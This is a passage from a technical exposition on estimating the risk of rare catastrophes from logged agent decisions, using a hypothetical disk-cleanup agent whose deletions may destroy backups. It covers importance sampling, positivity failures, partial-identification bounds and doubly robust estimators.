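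Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This makes estimates more stable but reduces the weight of catastrophes, the events that matter most here. With a limit of 10, one catastrophe in a log like Log 2 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which happens to be correct. But 90% of logs still give zero, so the average estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true risk.

A newer estimator does something similar more smoothly. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average with

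(1/λ) × ln[(1/*n*) Σ exp(λ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ)]

where λ is a negative number that the analyst chooses. Very large values of *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ then have little effect. Their guarantees allow outcomes so erratic that the variance is infinite, provided that a certain lower moment of the weighted outcome is finite. In a simulation with 1,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution whose mean was 1, the ordinary average had a mean squared error of 1.02 and the new estimator had one of 0.06. However, the new estimates were on average 0.16 too low.

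That bias is tolerable, and even cautious, when *y* is a reward such as advertising income, but it understates the danger when *y* is a catastrophe. On logs like Log 2, the new estimator with λ = −0.1 gives almost the same results as clipping at 10. Recording survival rather than catastrophe as the outcome reverses the bias, but then the estimated chance that the backup survives an alert is only about 91%, so the estimated risk is nearly 900 times too high.

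Part of the trouble is that most of this work judges estimators by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. For logs like Log 2, the unbiased estimator has a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. An estimator that ignored the log and always returned zero would have an error of 10⁻⁸, ten times lower. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimates with a formula that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when the estimate is exactly zero.

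Some researchers estimate the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) does this with importance weights, then chooses the policy with the best conservative risk estimate. According to the paper, the method is valid even where positivity fails, with error bounds computed from the data. These bounds can make the choice of policy more cautious, but the weighted distribution still assigns zero probability to any outcome missing from the log.

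### Limits that apply to every estimator

A better formula would not help much without further knowledge. Li and Munos (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, began with the simplest case, in which every decision has the same context. They calculated the lowest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator could achieve, and found that the error of importance sampling was larger by an extra factor. In this setting, averaging the outcomes of each action separately and then combining the averages usually works better, because every use of an action repeats the same experiment.

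Real contexts seldom repeat exactly. Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to contexts that vary continuously, and allowed outcomes to depend on them in any way within set limits. They proved that the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least proportional to the average squared weight (with each weight multiplied by the possible size of the outcome) divided by *n*. Importance sampling achieves this up to a constant factor, and so do doubly robust estimators, which add a fitted prediction of the outcome. The constant in the proof is large, so the result is more useful for understanding how the error grows than for calculating its exact size. To do substantially better, an analyst must know something about how outcomes depend on contexts. Such knowledge can help even when the data come from the target policy itself and need no correction. In that case, according to *On the Statistical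 Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a good model of outcomes can substantially improve on a simple average of the data.

### Long tasks

When a task involves many decisions, the weight for the whole task is the product of the weights for its steps. If the target policy is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million, and if it is half as likely, the weight is about one millionth. A few records with very large weights can then largely determine the estimate.

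One remedy is to weight each step's outcome only by the decisions made up to that point. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes that this often lowers the variance, especially in long tasks. It helps with a deletion at step 3 of 20, but not with a catastrophe at the last step, because the weight there still includes every decision.

Another remedy is to ignore the path that led to a situation. The weight is then the ratio of how often each policy reaches that situation and takes a given action there. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses weights of this kind. These weights avoid the long product, but the analyst has to estimate the frequencies, and the recorded situation must contain everything relevant to what happens next.

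*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proved that the problem can be unavoidable when that last condition fails. In its example, an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular corridor. It is unknown which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its success rate is either 25% or 75%, depending on that corridor. After a logged run passes through a gate, the agent's corridor no longer depends on which one it entered first, so only runs without a gate are informative.

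The old policy took every action with a probability of at least one in six, but in a 24-step task only about one logged run in 22,000 avoids every gate. To be right 90% of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged runs for a four-step task and 143,982 for a 24-step task. Seven runs of the target policy would be enough at any length. Jajoo built the example to be a worst case, so ordinary tasks may be much easier. The example shows that reasonable probabilities for each action do not guarantee useful data about a long sequence of actions, even when the outcome is common.

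### Choosing the sampling policy

So far the company has had to use the old policy's logs. Importance sampling works very differently when the company can choose the policy that generates the data. Suppose it runs a test policy on a disposable copy of its servers that deletes in half of all alerts. The weight on a deletion is then 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. The table compares three ways of producing 100,000 alerts.

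| Policy that produces the data | Share of deletions | Weight on a deletion | Expected catastrophes | Standard error as a share of the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy (as in Log 2) | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 316% |
| Target policy | 10% | 1 | 10 | 32% |
| Policy chosen for testing | 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 14% |

The formula is the same in every row. A safer policy causes a rare harm even less often than the target policy does, so its log contains few examples, and these get large weights. Sampling from a well-chosen test policy gives a better estimate than running the target policy directly, because the harm becomes common and small weights correct for its higher frequency. But this requires a faithful copy of the environment, where the catastrophes can happen safely.

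*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration in reinforcement learning that a perfect sampling policy exists when all rewards are positive and the environment is deterministic. This policy produces each sequence of actions with a probability proportional to the sequence's probability under the target policy multiplied by its reward. A single run would then give the target policy's exact expected reward. For a catastrophe, this would mean sampling only the runs that end in one, which requires already knowing which runs those are.

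Hanna and colleagues therefore had a program search for a good sampling policy. The program started with the target policy, ran it, and raised the probability of actions in runs where the weighted reward was large. On a four-by-four grid, they evaluated a partly trained policy with 100 runs of the sampling policy the program found. The squared error was 85% lower than with 100 runs of the partly trained policy itself. For a fully trained policy, whose results varied less, the error was 31% lower. In another test, one action ended the run with an unusually large reward, and the search helped most when the target policy seldom took that action.

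The search still has to find the rare event before it can make that event more common. It also controls only the agent's actions, so it can't increase the frequency of an event that happens by chance whatever the agent does. This limit partly applies to the disk agent, because a test policy can delete at every alert, but only one deletion in 1,000 will destroy the backup.

Testers can also choose the situations. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a walking robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. The paper draws test scenarios from a proposal distribution, which is chosen to make failures more frequent, and then weights the results to correct for the changed frequencies. It mixes in some ordinary sampling so that no scenario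 becomes impossible.

A poor proposal distribution can be worse than none, because the results may look convincing. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyzes what happens when the sample is too small for the chosen distribution. The test either finds no events and estimates zero, or accurately estimates the probability of only some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose wrong dates and faulty network connections can both cause backups to be lost, but the testers make only wrong dates more common. They will see many catastrophes with moderate weights and a small standard error. Their estimate will still be far too low if faulty connections cause most real losses and the test hasn't yet produced a loss of that kind.

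Li and colleagues combined a fixed log with a few chosen tests, which they call probes. They probe situations that the target policy often reaches but the log seldom covers. On a small grid where the target policy's true score was about 3, the log alone gave a mean squared error between 5.7 and 8.8, depending on the log's length. Five probes reduced it to about 0.1, while five runs of the target policy left it between 0.26 and 0.74. In a driving simulator that replayed real traffic, 1,000 logged scenarios and 50 probes gave a typical error of 0.011, compared with 0.038 for the log alone.

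These results concern average performance. The method chooses probes based on where the target policy goes, without considering where a disaster is most likely. A handful of probes would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 deletions. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work.

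## The positivity assumption and actions nobody took

Reweighting works only on actions that somebody took. Log 1 covers 100,000 alerts and contains no deletions, so an analyst has no deletion to reweight. Positivity is the assumption that the log has no such gap. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for violations.

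### Two ways the assumption can fail

As before, *b*(*a*|*x*) is the behavior policy's probability of taking action *a* in context *x*, and *t*(*a*|*x*) is the target policy's. Positivity holds if, for every context that can occur and every action,

*t*(*a*|*x*) > 0 implies *b*(*a*|*x*) > 0

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this condition full support. Whether it holds depends on the target policy. Log 1 satisfies it for any policy that only archives or asks, but not for one that sometimes deletes.

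Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two kinds of positivity failure. A structural failure occurs when nobody could have taken the action in that context. For example, doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, and an agent without permission to delete volumes cannot delete them. We could not learn the action's effect in that context even from an infinitely long log. A practical failure occurs when the action was possible but the log happens to contain few or no examples of it. More data can eventually fix this.

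We can't tell from the log alone which kind of failure has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 members of one group received a treatment. Perhaps people in that group can never go untreated. But if 1% of them do, a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated person 86% of the time. Similarly, a policy that deletes once in a million alerts would produce a log like Log 1 about 90% of the time. The company's engineers can find out which kind of failure it is by checking the agent's code and permissions.

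Structural failures also raise a conceptual problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions the philosophical difficulty of imagining the outcome of an action that had no chance of happening. For example, if an agent had no permission to delete, the result of a deletion may depend on how the agent would have gained that permission.

### Careful policies leave gaps

In Log 1, positivity fails by design. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that companies tend to give bad actions zero probability while collecting data, to limit harm to users. Khan, Saveski and Ugander add in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) that a policy that tries everything may be unethical or too expensive when the stakes are high. A policy that is better at avoiding dangerous actions therefore produces less data about them.

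Mean squared error can even be lower when the behavior policy never takes an action, since an estimate of zero has less error than importance sampling on logs like Log 2. Douglas and colleagues derived a condition under which adding an action to the behavior policy is guaranteed to reduce the error. For 100,000 alerts and a risk of one in 1,000 per deletion, the condition requires the policy to delete in more than about 1% of alerts, ten times as often as Log 2's policy did. Douglas and colleagues still reject the trivial solution of logging none of the target policy's actions, because it defeats the purpose of the evaluation.

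### Importance sampling on Log 1

Suppose, as for Log 2, that the target policy archives and asks in the same proportion as the old policy did. Every record in Log 1 then has a weight of 0.9 and an outcome of zero, so the estimated risk and its standard error are both zero.

Log 1 does better than Log 2 on the checks of the weights, even though it contains no information about deletion. All its weights are equal, so each record has 1/100,000 of the total weight and the effective sample size is 100,000, the highest possible value. The effective sample size for Log 2 is about 9,250.

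The average weight does reveal the problem. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that its expected value equals 1 minus the target policy's probability of taking actions that the old policy never takes. The average weight in Log 1 is 0.9, so 10% of the target policy's behavior is missing from the log. An analyst has to check for this shortfall, because it produces no error message. The self-normalized estimator hides it by rescaling the weights to average 1.

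The estimate also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome, because importance sampling in effect gives every missing action an outcome of zero. This treats deletion as perfectly safe if 1 stands for a catastrophe, but if 1 stands for survival, it treats every deletion as destroying the backup. The estimated survival rate is then 90%, and the estimated risk is 10%. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect when they trained policies on logs with missing actions. Shifting all the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made the policies learned by ordinary importance sampling much worse, although the order of the outcomes had not changed.

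### Bounds without overlap

Those two estimates, 0 and 10%, are the limits of what Log 1 allows. The target policy's risk is

0.90 × (risk of archiving or asking) + 0.10 × (risk of deleting)

The log shows that the risk in the first term is close to zero. It has no data on the risk in the second term, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The total is therefore between 0 and 10%, and the width of that range is the probability that the target policy takes an action missing from the log. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and Khan and colleagues apply them to off-policy evaluation.

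A longer log of the same kind would not narrow the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates statistical imprecision, which comes from a limited sample, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows. Even after a billion alerts without a deletion, the risk could still be anywhere between 0 and 10%. The 100 clean deletions in Log 2 brought the upper limit down to 0.3%.

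Many researchers dislike reporting a range. Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude" and argues that the scientific community and the public reward them. Reporting that the target policy has zero risk, based on Log 1, would be a clear example.

A wide range can still guide a decision. If a policy deletes with probability *q* and its other actions are safe, its risk cannot exceed *q*, even if every deletion is a catastrophe. A company that tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 alerts could allow one deletion in 10,000 alerts without knowing how dangerous deletion is. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a similar limit on the total probability a learned policy gives to unlogged actions. Their method did well in experiments that measured average performance on image-classification and credit-card data. For the disk agent, such a limit would lose nearly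 all the benefit, because it would allow only 10 deletions per 100,000 alerts instead of 10,000 deletions.

### How smoothness narrows the bounds

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the risk of an action changes gradually from one context to another. If *r*(*x*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* causes a catastrophe in context *x*, the assumption is that

|*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*′, *a*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

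This assumption has the same form as Plaut and colleagues' local generalization assumption, but it concerns the outcomes of one action rather than a mentor's advice. An analyst can use contexts where the old policy took the action to limit the risk in contexts where the policy did not.

Suppose a different log contains many deletions of volumes at least 12 months old but no deletions of younger ones, and the risk for a 12-month-old volume is 0.1%. If *L* is 0.1 percentage points per month, the risk for a seven-month-old volume is at most 0.1% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.6%. If *L* is one percentage point per month, the limit rises to 5.1%.

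Another possible assumption is that risk changes in only one direction, for example that younger volumes are always more dangerous to delete. The seven-month-old volume then has a risk of at least 0.1%, but the risk could be as high as 100%. Careful policies tend to take an action only where it seems safest, so this assumption will often give a lower limit on the risk when the company needs an upper one.

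Khan and colleagues tested their method on visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site had chosen its featured articles at random. They kept only the records that could have come from a policy that showed less promising articles only to users who were likely to click. They used these records to evaluate policies that showed such articles to more people. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap. With *L* = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's, and the improvement was greatest when the smallest share of data points lacked overlap. A fitted model used without bounds overestimated the number of clicks, which the researchers could see only because they also had the random data.

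Nobody can learn *L* from the log alone. The fastest change in risk among the logged contexts gives a minimum value for *L*, but the risk may change much faster elsewhere. Even the minimum can take a lot of data to find. In a simulation based on a yeast data set, the fitted outcomes were consistent with *L* = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000, so an analyst with 5,000 records would almost never have had reason to doubt that value.

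Khan and colleagues therefore suggest working out how smooth the outcomes must be for a policy to meet the required standard, and then judging whether that is plausible, rather than choosing *L* in advance. In the example above, a company that accepts a risk of 0.6% for seven-month-old volumes must believe that *L* is no more than 0.1 points per month. That belief is hard to defend if newer volumes are more likely to be the only copy.

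Smoothness doesn't help with Log 1, because it only lets us use information about one deletion to estimate the risk of another, and Log 1 contains no deletions. Even with *L* = 0, which makes every deletion equally risky, that shared risk could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Borrowing data from elsewhere

Recent methods draw on other data for the missing information. *DOLCE* (2025) builds its weights from earlier contexts. An old policy may never delete when the current alert looks a certain way, yet have some chance of deleting given what the server looked like a day before. The bias cancels only if there is overlap in those earlier contexts and a further invariance assumption holds.

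Many real systems are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given context. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked lists, such as search results, fail badly on logs from such systems because they rely on some randomness in the old policy. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses both deterministic logs and new actions that never appear in the log by adding logs from other domains, such as other countries or hospitals.

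Log 1 is a case of this last kind, and another firm's log of deletions could help the company. But the company would have to assume that the other firm's servers resemble its own in the ways that make deletion dangerous. Somebody must also have carried out the deletions. If the other firm has made 100 of them without losing a backup, the upper limit on the chance of losing one is still 3% per deletion.

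Analysts can also fill the gap with a statistical model, but this may hide the problem. In the example of the 15 treated people, a simple logistic regression gives members of that group a positive probability of going untreated, so the weights are finite and the calculation runs. Zivich and colleagues found that a random forest, a more flexible method, gave similar probabilities when each of its final groups had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it gave a probability of zero and the calculation failed, so whether an analyst noticed the gap would depend on this software setting.

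A model can fit the log well and still be wrong about untried actions. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives an example in which a treatment always raises a patient's score by 1, but the old policy never gives it. Patients start with a score of 0 or 1. A formula that predicts no change for untreated patients and a score of 0 for treated ones fits every record. It would be wrong for every treated patient, whose true score would be 1 or 2.

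### Remedies and the questions they answer

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, review several common remedies and conclude that all of them replace the original question with one that can be answered from the data. The disk company wants to know how dangerous it would be to delete in 10% of alerts. A remedy helps the company only if the new question is close enough to that one.

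Trimming means dropping the contexts that lack overlap. In Log 1 this removes every alert. In the log of older volumes it leaves only volumes at least 12 months old, so the company learns nothing about the younger ones it was worried about. Sachdeva and colleagues studied a related remedy that keeps the contexts but removes unlogged actions from the target policy. For Log 1 this produces a policy that only archives and asks, which has a risk close to zero but is not the policy the company wants to switch on.

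Overlap weights do something similar gradually. If the old policy deletes with probability *p* in some context, that context gets a weight of *p*(1 − *p*). The weight is 0.25 where the policy deletes half the time, about 0.001 where it deletes once in 1,000 alerts, and zero where it never deletes. The estimates are usually stable, but they mostly describe contexts in which the old policy deleted about half the time. A careful policy deletes that often where deletion looks fairly safe, so the method gives the least weight to the dangerous contexts, which matter most.

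Analysts can instead evaluate small shifts in the old policy. One version multiplies the odds of each action by a fixed factor. This avoids the structural positivity assumption because an action with zero probability stays at zero. For Log 1, the shifted policy is therefore the same as the old policy. For Log 2, doubling the odds of deletion raises its share from 0.1% to 0.2% of alerts, and the log supports an upper limit of about 0.006% on the resulting risk. The target policy's odds of deletion, however, are 111 times the old policy's. The company could reach them by doubling the odds repeatedly and collecting a new log each time, but after six doublings it would be deleting in 6% of alerts and losing about six backups per 100,000 alerts.

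*Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development* examines how rising temperatures might affect two-year-olds' language. To avoid structural violations, the researchers considered only increases that were plausible given their data and excluded the extreme ones projected under high emissions. This was sound statistical practice, but limiting the study to smaller shifts left out the scenarios needed to assess the worst case.

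Deliberately randomizing actions leaves the original question unchanged. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use the log for the actions it covers and try only the missing ones, with as few trials as possible. This is sensible when the missing action is an unfamiliar film recommendation, but the disk agent would have to delete real volumes. A hundred random deletions would reduce the upper limit on the target policy's risk from 10% to 0.3% if all went well, but there is about a 10% chance that they would destroy at least one backup. The company could make the trial safer by moving each volume to a hidden store for a month and recording whether anyone needed it. It would then be testing a reversible action and assuming that real deletions would go wrong in the same cases.

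### Why richer contexts make overlap harder

If the old policy deleted only volumes labeled as having a duplicate, adding that label to the log removes the bias described in the last section. But it also shows that the old policy never deleted a volume without the label, so positivity fails for those volumes. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension in general. Recording more of the context makes the log more likely to contain everything that influenced the choice, but it also makes the choice easier to predict, and positivity fails when the choice is perfectly predictable.

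Most of the statistical guarantees require strict overlap, which means that every action's probability must stay above some fixed minimum in every context, not just above zero. D'Amour and colleagues show that this is hard to satisfy when contexts have many features. Suppose a policy takes an action half the time overall, and the action's probability always stays between 10% and 90%. If the context has 100 independent features, their means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations, averaged across the features, between the cases where the policy takes the action and those where it does not. With 10,000 features, the limit is 0.027. A policy that responds slightly to each of thousands of features can easily exceed that limit. The requirement is less restrictive when the features are strongly correlated or when only a few of them affect the choice.

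If a classifier can predict with 99% accuracy which of two actions the old policy took from the context, at most 10% of the records can have propensities between 10% and 90%. An analyst who trims to that range must discard at least 90% of the records.

Rich contexts also cause practical failures of positivity. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a volume give more than a million combinations, and the 100 deletions in Log 2 can cover at most 100 of them. If the engineers randomized the deletions, they can still estimate the average risk without bias, because they know the propensities. But to estimate the risk for a particular kind of volume, they have to assume that it resembles some of the volumes the agent deleted.

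### Long tasks and language models

In a task with several steps, positivity must hold at each one. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states the condition relative to the target policy. If a history could arise both in the data and under the target policy, every action the target policy might take next must also have been possible at that point in the data. One missing action can therefore leave the data with no record of anything that would follow it. If the old agent never obtained administrator access, its log contains nothing about what an agent would do with that access, however varied its other actions were.

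Practical failures can build up over many steps even without such a gap. In Jajoo's two-corridor example, hardly any long run avoided every gate.

Language models formally satisfy positivity, but this doesn't solve the problem in practice. At each step a model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any text, including any dangerous command. Suppose that a deletion command is 20 tokens long and the old model gave each token a probability of 1%. The probability of the whole command is then 10⁻⁴⁰, and the company would need about 10⁴⁰ logged responses to expect a single example. If a new model writes the command in one response out of ten, that example would have a weight of 10³⁹. No log of realistic size would contain it, so the estimate would be zero, as it is for Log 1.

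Several commands can delete the same volume, so the relevant figure is their combined probability, which is higher than the probability of any one of them. Safety training aims to make that small too. Some systems also choose only among the most likely tokens at each step, which gives all other tokens a probability of exactly zero, so positivity fails even formally.

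## Doubly robust estimators

Importance sampling uses only the outcomes in the log, so it has little data on rare actions and none on missing ones. An outcome model uses the context and the action to predict an outcome for every action, but its predictions may be wrong. Doubly robust estimators start with the model's prediction and correct it using the weighted log data. The result is reliable if either the model or the weights are right. When the log contains no catastrophes, however, the correction can cancel the model's justified prediction of catastrophic risk.

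### The formula

Let *m*(*x*, *a*) be the model's predicted probability that action *a* causes a catastrophe in context *x*. The model's prediction for the whole target policy in that context is

*M*(*x*) = Σ *t*(*a*|*x*) × *m*(*x*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the actions. The doubly robust estimate is the average over all *n* logged alerts of this prediction plus a correction:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*M*(*x*ᵢ) + *w*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))]

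The correction is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the importance weight. It raises the estimate if catastrophes were more common in the log than the model predicted, and lowers it if they were less common. If the model predicts zero everywhere, only the weighted outcomes remain, and the estimator reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) traces the formula to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently published a more general version in 1994, for regression with incomplete data. A log is incomplete in the same sense, because it lacks the outcomes of actions that weren't taken. Dudík and colleagues applied the method to policy evaluation in 2011.

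### Why the two errors multiply

Suppose the analyst uses propensities *b̂*(*a*|*x*), which may differ from the true *b*(*a*|*x*), so that the weights are *t*(*a*|*x*)/*b̂*(*a*|*x*). As before, *r*(*x*, *a*) is the true probability that the action causes a catastrophe. In a single context, the expected value of the estimate is

Σ *t*(*a*|*x*) *m*(*x*, *a*) + Σ *b*(*a*|*x*) × [*t*(*a*|*x*)/*b̂*(*a*|*x*)] × [*r*(*x*, *a*) − *m*(*x*, *a*)]

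Subtracting the true risk, Σ *t*(*a*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *a*), and collecting terms gives the average error:

Σ *t*(*a*|*x*) × [*m*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *a*)] × [1 − *b*(*a*|*x*)/*b̂*(*a*|*x*)]

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the relative error in the propensity. If either is zero, the product is zero and the estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true risk as the log grows. Dudík and colleagues derived this form of the error by assuming that the analyst fits the model and the propensities on data not used for the estimate, such as one half of the log.

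When the model and the assumed behavior of the old policy are both slightly wrong, the doubly robust estimate can have a smaller error than either method alone. Suppose the model predicts that 0.12% of deletions destroy the backup, but the true figure is 0.1%, and the engineers believe that the old policy deleted in 0.2% of alerts, but it did so in 0.1%. The model alone overestimates the risk by 20%, and importance sampling underestimates it by 50% on average. The doubly robust estimate is 10% too high on average, because the two errors multiply and 20% of 50% is 10%.

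If the old policy never took a particular action, *b*(*a*|*x*) is zero and the second bracket equals one. None of the model's error is then corrected, so the estimate is no more accurate than the model's.

Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on nine public classification data sets. They treated each classifier as a policy and revealed the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example. Estimates from the model alone were badly biased. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less.

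That last advantage almost disappears for a rare catastrophe. Dudík and colleagues found that randomness in the outcomes contributes the same variance to both estimators. In Log 2, it accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, so even a model with the exact risk per deletion would leave the standard error at about three times the risk. A model that could identify which volumes were the last copy would reduce the standard error to about a tenth of the risk, because it could predict the outcome of each deletion. But nobody can learn to recognize those volumes from a log in which no deletion went wrong.

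### Sequences of actions

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to tasks with many steps. Their method works backward from the last step, treating each step as a separate decision whose outcome includes everything that follows. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the estimate from step *k* onward is

*V*ₖ = *M*(*s*ₖ) + *w*ₖ × [*y*ₖ + *V*ₖ₊₁ − *m*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)]

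Here *s*ₖ is the situation at step *k*, *y*ₖ is 1 if the catastrophe happens at that step, and *V* is zero after the last step. The model now has to predict the chance of a catastrophe at step *k* or later if the agent follows the target policy after its current action.

A good model keeps the gap between predicted and observed returns small, so large importance weights add less variance. Jiang and Li proved that the variance depends on the model's error in this way, but also that the method removes only the variance caused by the old policy's choice of actions. If the environment is random, the variance can be large even with a perfect model.

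### The estimate on the two logs

Analysts usually fit the outcome model to the log. Neither log contains a catastrophe, so a model flexible enough to fit the data predicts zero risk for every action. Its errors on the log are also all zero, which makes the doubly robust estimate and its standard error zero. Combining the outcome model with importance weighting adds nothing here, because both use the same data, which contains no catastrophes.

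Now suppose the engineers have outside information, perhaps from the storage vendor, that deletion destroys the backup in 2 of every 1,000 uses. This is twice the true rate, but it is still a useful warning. The target policy deletes in 10% of alerts, so the model's estimate of the policy's risk is 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 alerts.

Log 1 contains no deletions, and the model correctly predicts that archiving and asking are safe. The correction is therefore zero, and the estimate stays at 2 in 10,000, which is the vendor's figure multiplied by the share of deletions. Every record contributes the same amount, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though none of the 100,000 alerts tested the vendor's figure.

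In Log 2, each of the 100 deletions went well, so the model's error on each is 0 − 0.002 = −0.002, with a weight of 100. The correction is

(100 × 100 × −0.002) / 100,000 = −0.0002

This cancels the model's prediction, and the estimate is zero. The same would happen if the vendor had said that deletion fails once in five uses. With exactly 100 deletions in the log, the model's prediction for deletion always cancels, leaving the importance sampling estimate. If the log had happened to contain 110 deletions, all harmless, the estimated risk would be −0.2 in 10,000.

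Yet 100 clean deletions are weak evidence against the warning. If deletion really failed twice in 1,000 uses, 100 deletions would still all succeed 82% of the time. The estimator replaces the predicted failure rate with the observed one, even when the observed rate comes from very few trials. Its errors average out over many logs, but the company has only one log.

The standard error for Log 2 is about 0.2 in 10,000, so the usual 95% interval, based on a normal approximation, runs from −0.4 to 0.4 in 10,000 and excludes the true risk of 1 in 10,000. Jiang and Li also describe a stricter interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values. It puts the upper limit on the risk at about 43%, although the risk cannot exceed 10%. They note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and use the normal approximation instead, which works reasonably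 well for ordinary rewards but not for Log 2.

### What outside knowledge can add

With a prior, the company can take the warning into account and still give the clean record its proper weight. Suppose the engineers trust the vendor's figure as much as they would a record of 500 deletions with one failure. After 100 more deletions without a failure, they estimate a risk of one in 600 per deletion, which makes the target policy's risk 1.7 in 10,000. The next table compares this result with those of the other methods.

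| Method | Log 1: catastrophes per 10,000 alerts | Log 2: catastrophes per 10,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, model fitted to the log | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, vendor's figure | 2 | 0 |
| Prior worth 500 deletions, average | 2 | 1.7 |
| Same prior, 95% upper limit | 6 | 5 |
| 95% upper limit without a prior | 1,000 | 30 |
| True risk | 1 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on how much the engineers trust the vendor. If they give the vendor's figure only as much weight as 50 deletions, the average for Log 2 falls to 0.7 in 10,000. The upper limit without a prior doesn't depend on this judgement, but it is far looser.

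Another option, described by Taufiq, is to use the model alone when the weights are large, since the correction is least reliable there. If the cut-off were below 100, the estimate for Log 2 would be 2 in 10,000. The warning would remain, but the 100 clean deletions would have no effect on the estimate.

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation is a doubly robust method that adjusts the model's predictions instead of adding a correction at the end. Its final estimate is an average of predicted probabilities, so it must lie between 0 and 100%. *Estimating Effects on Rare Outcomes* (Balzer and van der Laan, 2013) adds narrower limits, chosen from knowledge of the subject. Another version of the work, *Estimating Effects with Rare Outcomes and High Dimensional Covariates*, describes them as bounds on the average outcome for a given action and context. In Balzer and van der Laan's simulations,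 the new estimator did at least as well as the standard targeted method, ordinary weighting and matching, and it remained unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities were right.

Suppose the engineers are sure that deletion fails between 1 and 50 times in 10,000 uses. If Log 2 had contained one destroyed backup, importance sampling would have estimated a risk of 10 in 10,000, but the upper limit would reduce the estimate to 5 in 10,000. For the actual log, which has no failures, the estimate would fall to the lowest risk the limits allow, 0.1 in 10,000. This is no longer zero, but it is only a tenth of the true risk. The engineers cannot use the data to distinguish between failure rates within the limits, so the lower limit determines the estimate.

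*Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (2019) concerns outcomes such as sudden infant death, which are so rare that a study may not contain any cases. It suggests using hierarchical models, which estimate several related quantities together, and data on events that tend to precede the outcome. An analyst who uses such data for the disk agent must still justify the link between the earlier events and a lost backup.

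### When both models are slightly wrong

The proof guarantees a good estimate if one of the two models is right. Kang and Schafer tested what happens when both are only approximately right. They simulated people with four traits that determined both a numerical outcome and the chance that the outcome was missing, then tried to estimate the population's average outcome, which was 210. The analyst saw distorted versions of the traits and had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. In one sample, the fitted regression explained 81% of the variation in the outcome. For both the outcome and the propensity, the wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with the right model's.

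The results below are for 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each, with both models wrong.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weights alone | 12.10 | 2.80 |
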